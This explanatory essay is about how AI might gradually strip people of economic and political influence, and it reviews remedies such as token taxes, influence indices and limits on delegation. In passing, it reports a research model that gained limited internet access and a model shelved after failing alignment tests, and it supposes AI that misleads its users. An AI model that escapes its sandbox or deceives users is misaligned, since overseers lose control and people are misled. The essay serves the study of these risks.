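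### Why people might look away

A commenter on *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* also expects resistance. The commenter argues that the public doesn't trust AI and will probably react once AI's power is clearly visible, if there is time.

Kulveit suggests in his 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people may see the danger and still talk themselves out of worrying about it. Believing that humanity could lose its place in the world is painful, especially for someone who helps to build AI or earns money from it, so ideas that remove the pain should spread easily. Two such ideas are that AI is humanity's worthy successor and that nobody can stop it. Intelligent, honest people can find these ideas attractive too.

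Davidson, trying to argue against his own view, gives another reason why critics might lose influence even if they were right. People who distrust AI will use it less and start fewer AI companies, so they will have less money and hold fewer senior jobs. People who do use it will want to feel good about doing so, and may change their beliefs to justify it. In his scenario, people treat warnings as personal attacks and ignore even rigorous studies showing that their AI misleads them.

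He doubts that culture would change this much, partly because radical changes often happen as older generations die and younger ones who think differently replace them. If AI helps people live far longer, those who remember being in charge will still be alive to object.

### What people did in 2026

So far, the public is paying attention. In October 2026, AP-NORC published a poll titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. But people can dislike the pace of AI and still use it, and more than half of American employees use it at work. The poll shows that people have noticed something, but it doesn't show that they would accept a lower income to stop it.

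Developers have also shown that they can stop for a while. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that a central system can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Reuters reported in late September that the company had also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests.

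These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and probably cost it money, which counts against the idea that competition makes any restraint impossible. But the company was reacting to specific faults in its models. When an insurance company's staff stop understanding how it settles claims, there is no comparable fault to alert them. Neither pause lasted longer than two weeks, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The pauses also applied to work on new models, so they didn't test whether customers could manage without the old ones.

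A slowdown involving several companies might run into legal trouble. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

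The lawsuit's claims are unproven and the companies may win, but the case shows how people's interests can conflict. The subscribers are using the courts, a form of human control, to defend their interests as customers. If they succeed, companies may find it harder to agree on a slowdown that many of the same people say they want.

### Measuring influence, taxing AI and sharing ownership

Most proposed remedies address one step in the argument. Measuring human influence, for example, would help people notice its loss. Governments could track labour's share of national income, the sources of tax revenue and how often officials reject an AI's recommendation. They could combine these measures with Sahoo's index of people's part in culture.

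Publishing such numbers might change what people do. Jedlička notes that economic indices can help create the reality they describe, and a falling index of human influence could give protesters something to rally around. But institutions could also learn to score well on the index without giving people real influence. If it counted decisions that a person had approved, a bank could hire someone to approve every decision without reviewing it.

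A tax on AI could protect the government's revenue when wages fall. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of the economy:

maximum labour tax = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxed work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of the economy when capital receives 40% of income, and under 10% when capital receives 90%.

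Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a percentage tax on the tokens that customers buy. At a rate of 10%, someone who bought $20 worth would pay $2 in tax. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. Cloud computing companies would count the tokens, because AI companies might report too few. The proposal still needs a way to handle firms that run AI on their own computers. It is a research plan, so it can't show how well the tax would work.

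The tax would do little to keep people in work, because it wouldn't apply when one business buys AI from another to make its own products. An insurer could replace its entire claims department with AI without paying the tax. But the revenue would come from ordinary customers' spending, so the government would still have some reason to care whether they had money. A tax on a few AI companies would make the government depend on those companies instead. The proposal is to pass the tax before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

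Spreading ownership would protect people's incomes and perhaps some of their bargaining power. Alaska provides evidence about incomes. Since 1982, it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and the payments are very popular. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend to about half of what the usual formula would have given, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Sharing wealth can work for a long time, but people who depend on it still need political power to protect it.

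If people could run good AI models on their own computers, no company could cut them off or secretly change the advice they received. But wider access would also make dangerous uses of AI harder to prevent, and a serious attack might persuade governments to take control of the technology.

### AI representatives and limits on delegation

Davidson thinks that giving everyone an AI that actively represented their political interests could solve many problems with overseeing the state. The AI could read every bill, tell its user how the bill would affect her, and object on her behalf. This would protect citizens' influence over the state, provided the state had to listen.

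In a simpler experiment in Taiwan in 2015, volunteers and officials used an online tool called Polis to collect opinions on how to regulate Uber. The software grouped people by their views and found statements that all the groups supported, and the government used several of them in its new rules. This shows that software can help thousands of people find common ground, but the government had chosen to take part and didn't have to follow the results.

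Limits on delegation would protect people's ability to take back control. Governments could forbid AIs to own property or sit on company boards. Sahoo would go further. He would set up budgets for long-term work that politicians couldn't divert in a crisis, and require people to make some major decisions themselves, even if AI would decide better. He also wants stronger barriers between business, politics and culture, such as limits on companies' political spending, so that a loss in one would do less damage to the others.

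He considers milder measures too weak. In his simulation, people lost the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years if nobody acted. Registers for challenging AI decisions and rules that reserved attention for important problems delayed this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures depend on his model's assumptions, not on data from any real government. Even if they were right, a delay of ten years or more would be valuable because it would give people several more elections to adopt something stronger.

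Davidson opposes keeping people in their roles once there is strong evidence that AI is deeply aligned, because he thinks AI would then make better decisions. But a rule could keep people in practice without keeping them in charge of everything. In 2013 the US aviation regulator found that pilots were making more mistakes in manual flying and urged airlines to let them fly by hand more often, though the autopilot still does most of the flying. Airlines can do this because the practice costs little and they all want to avoid crashes. An army that regularly switched off its AI to keep its officers in practice would have to trust its enemies not to attack while it was off.
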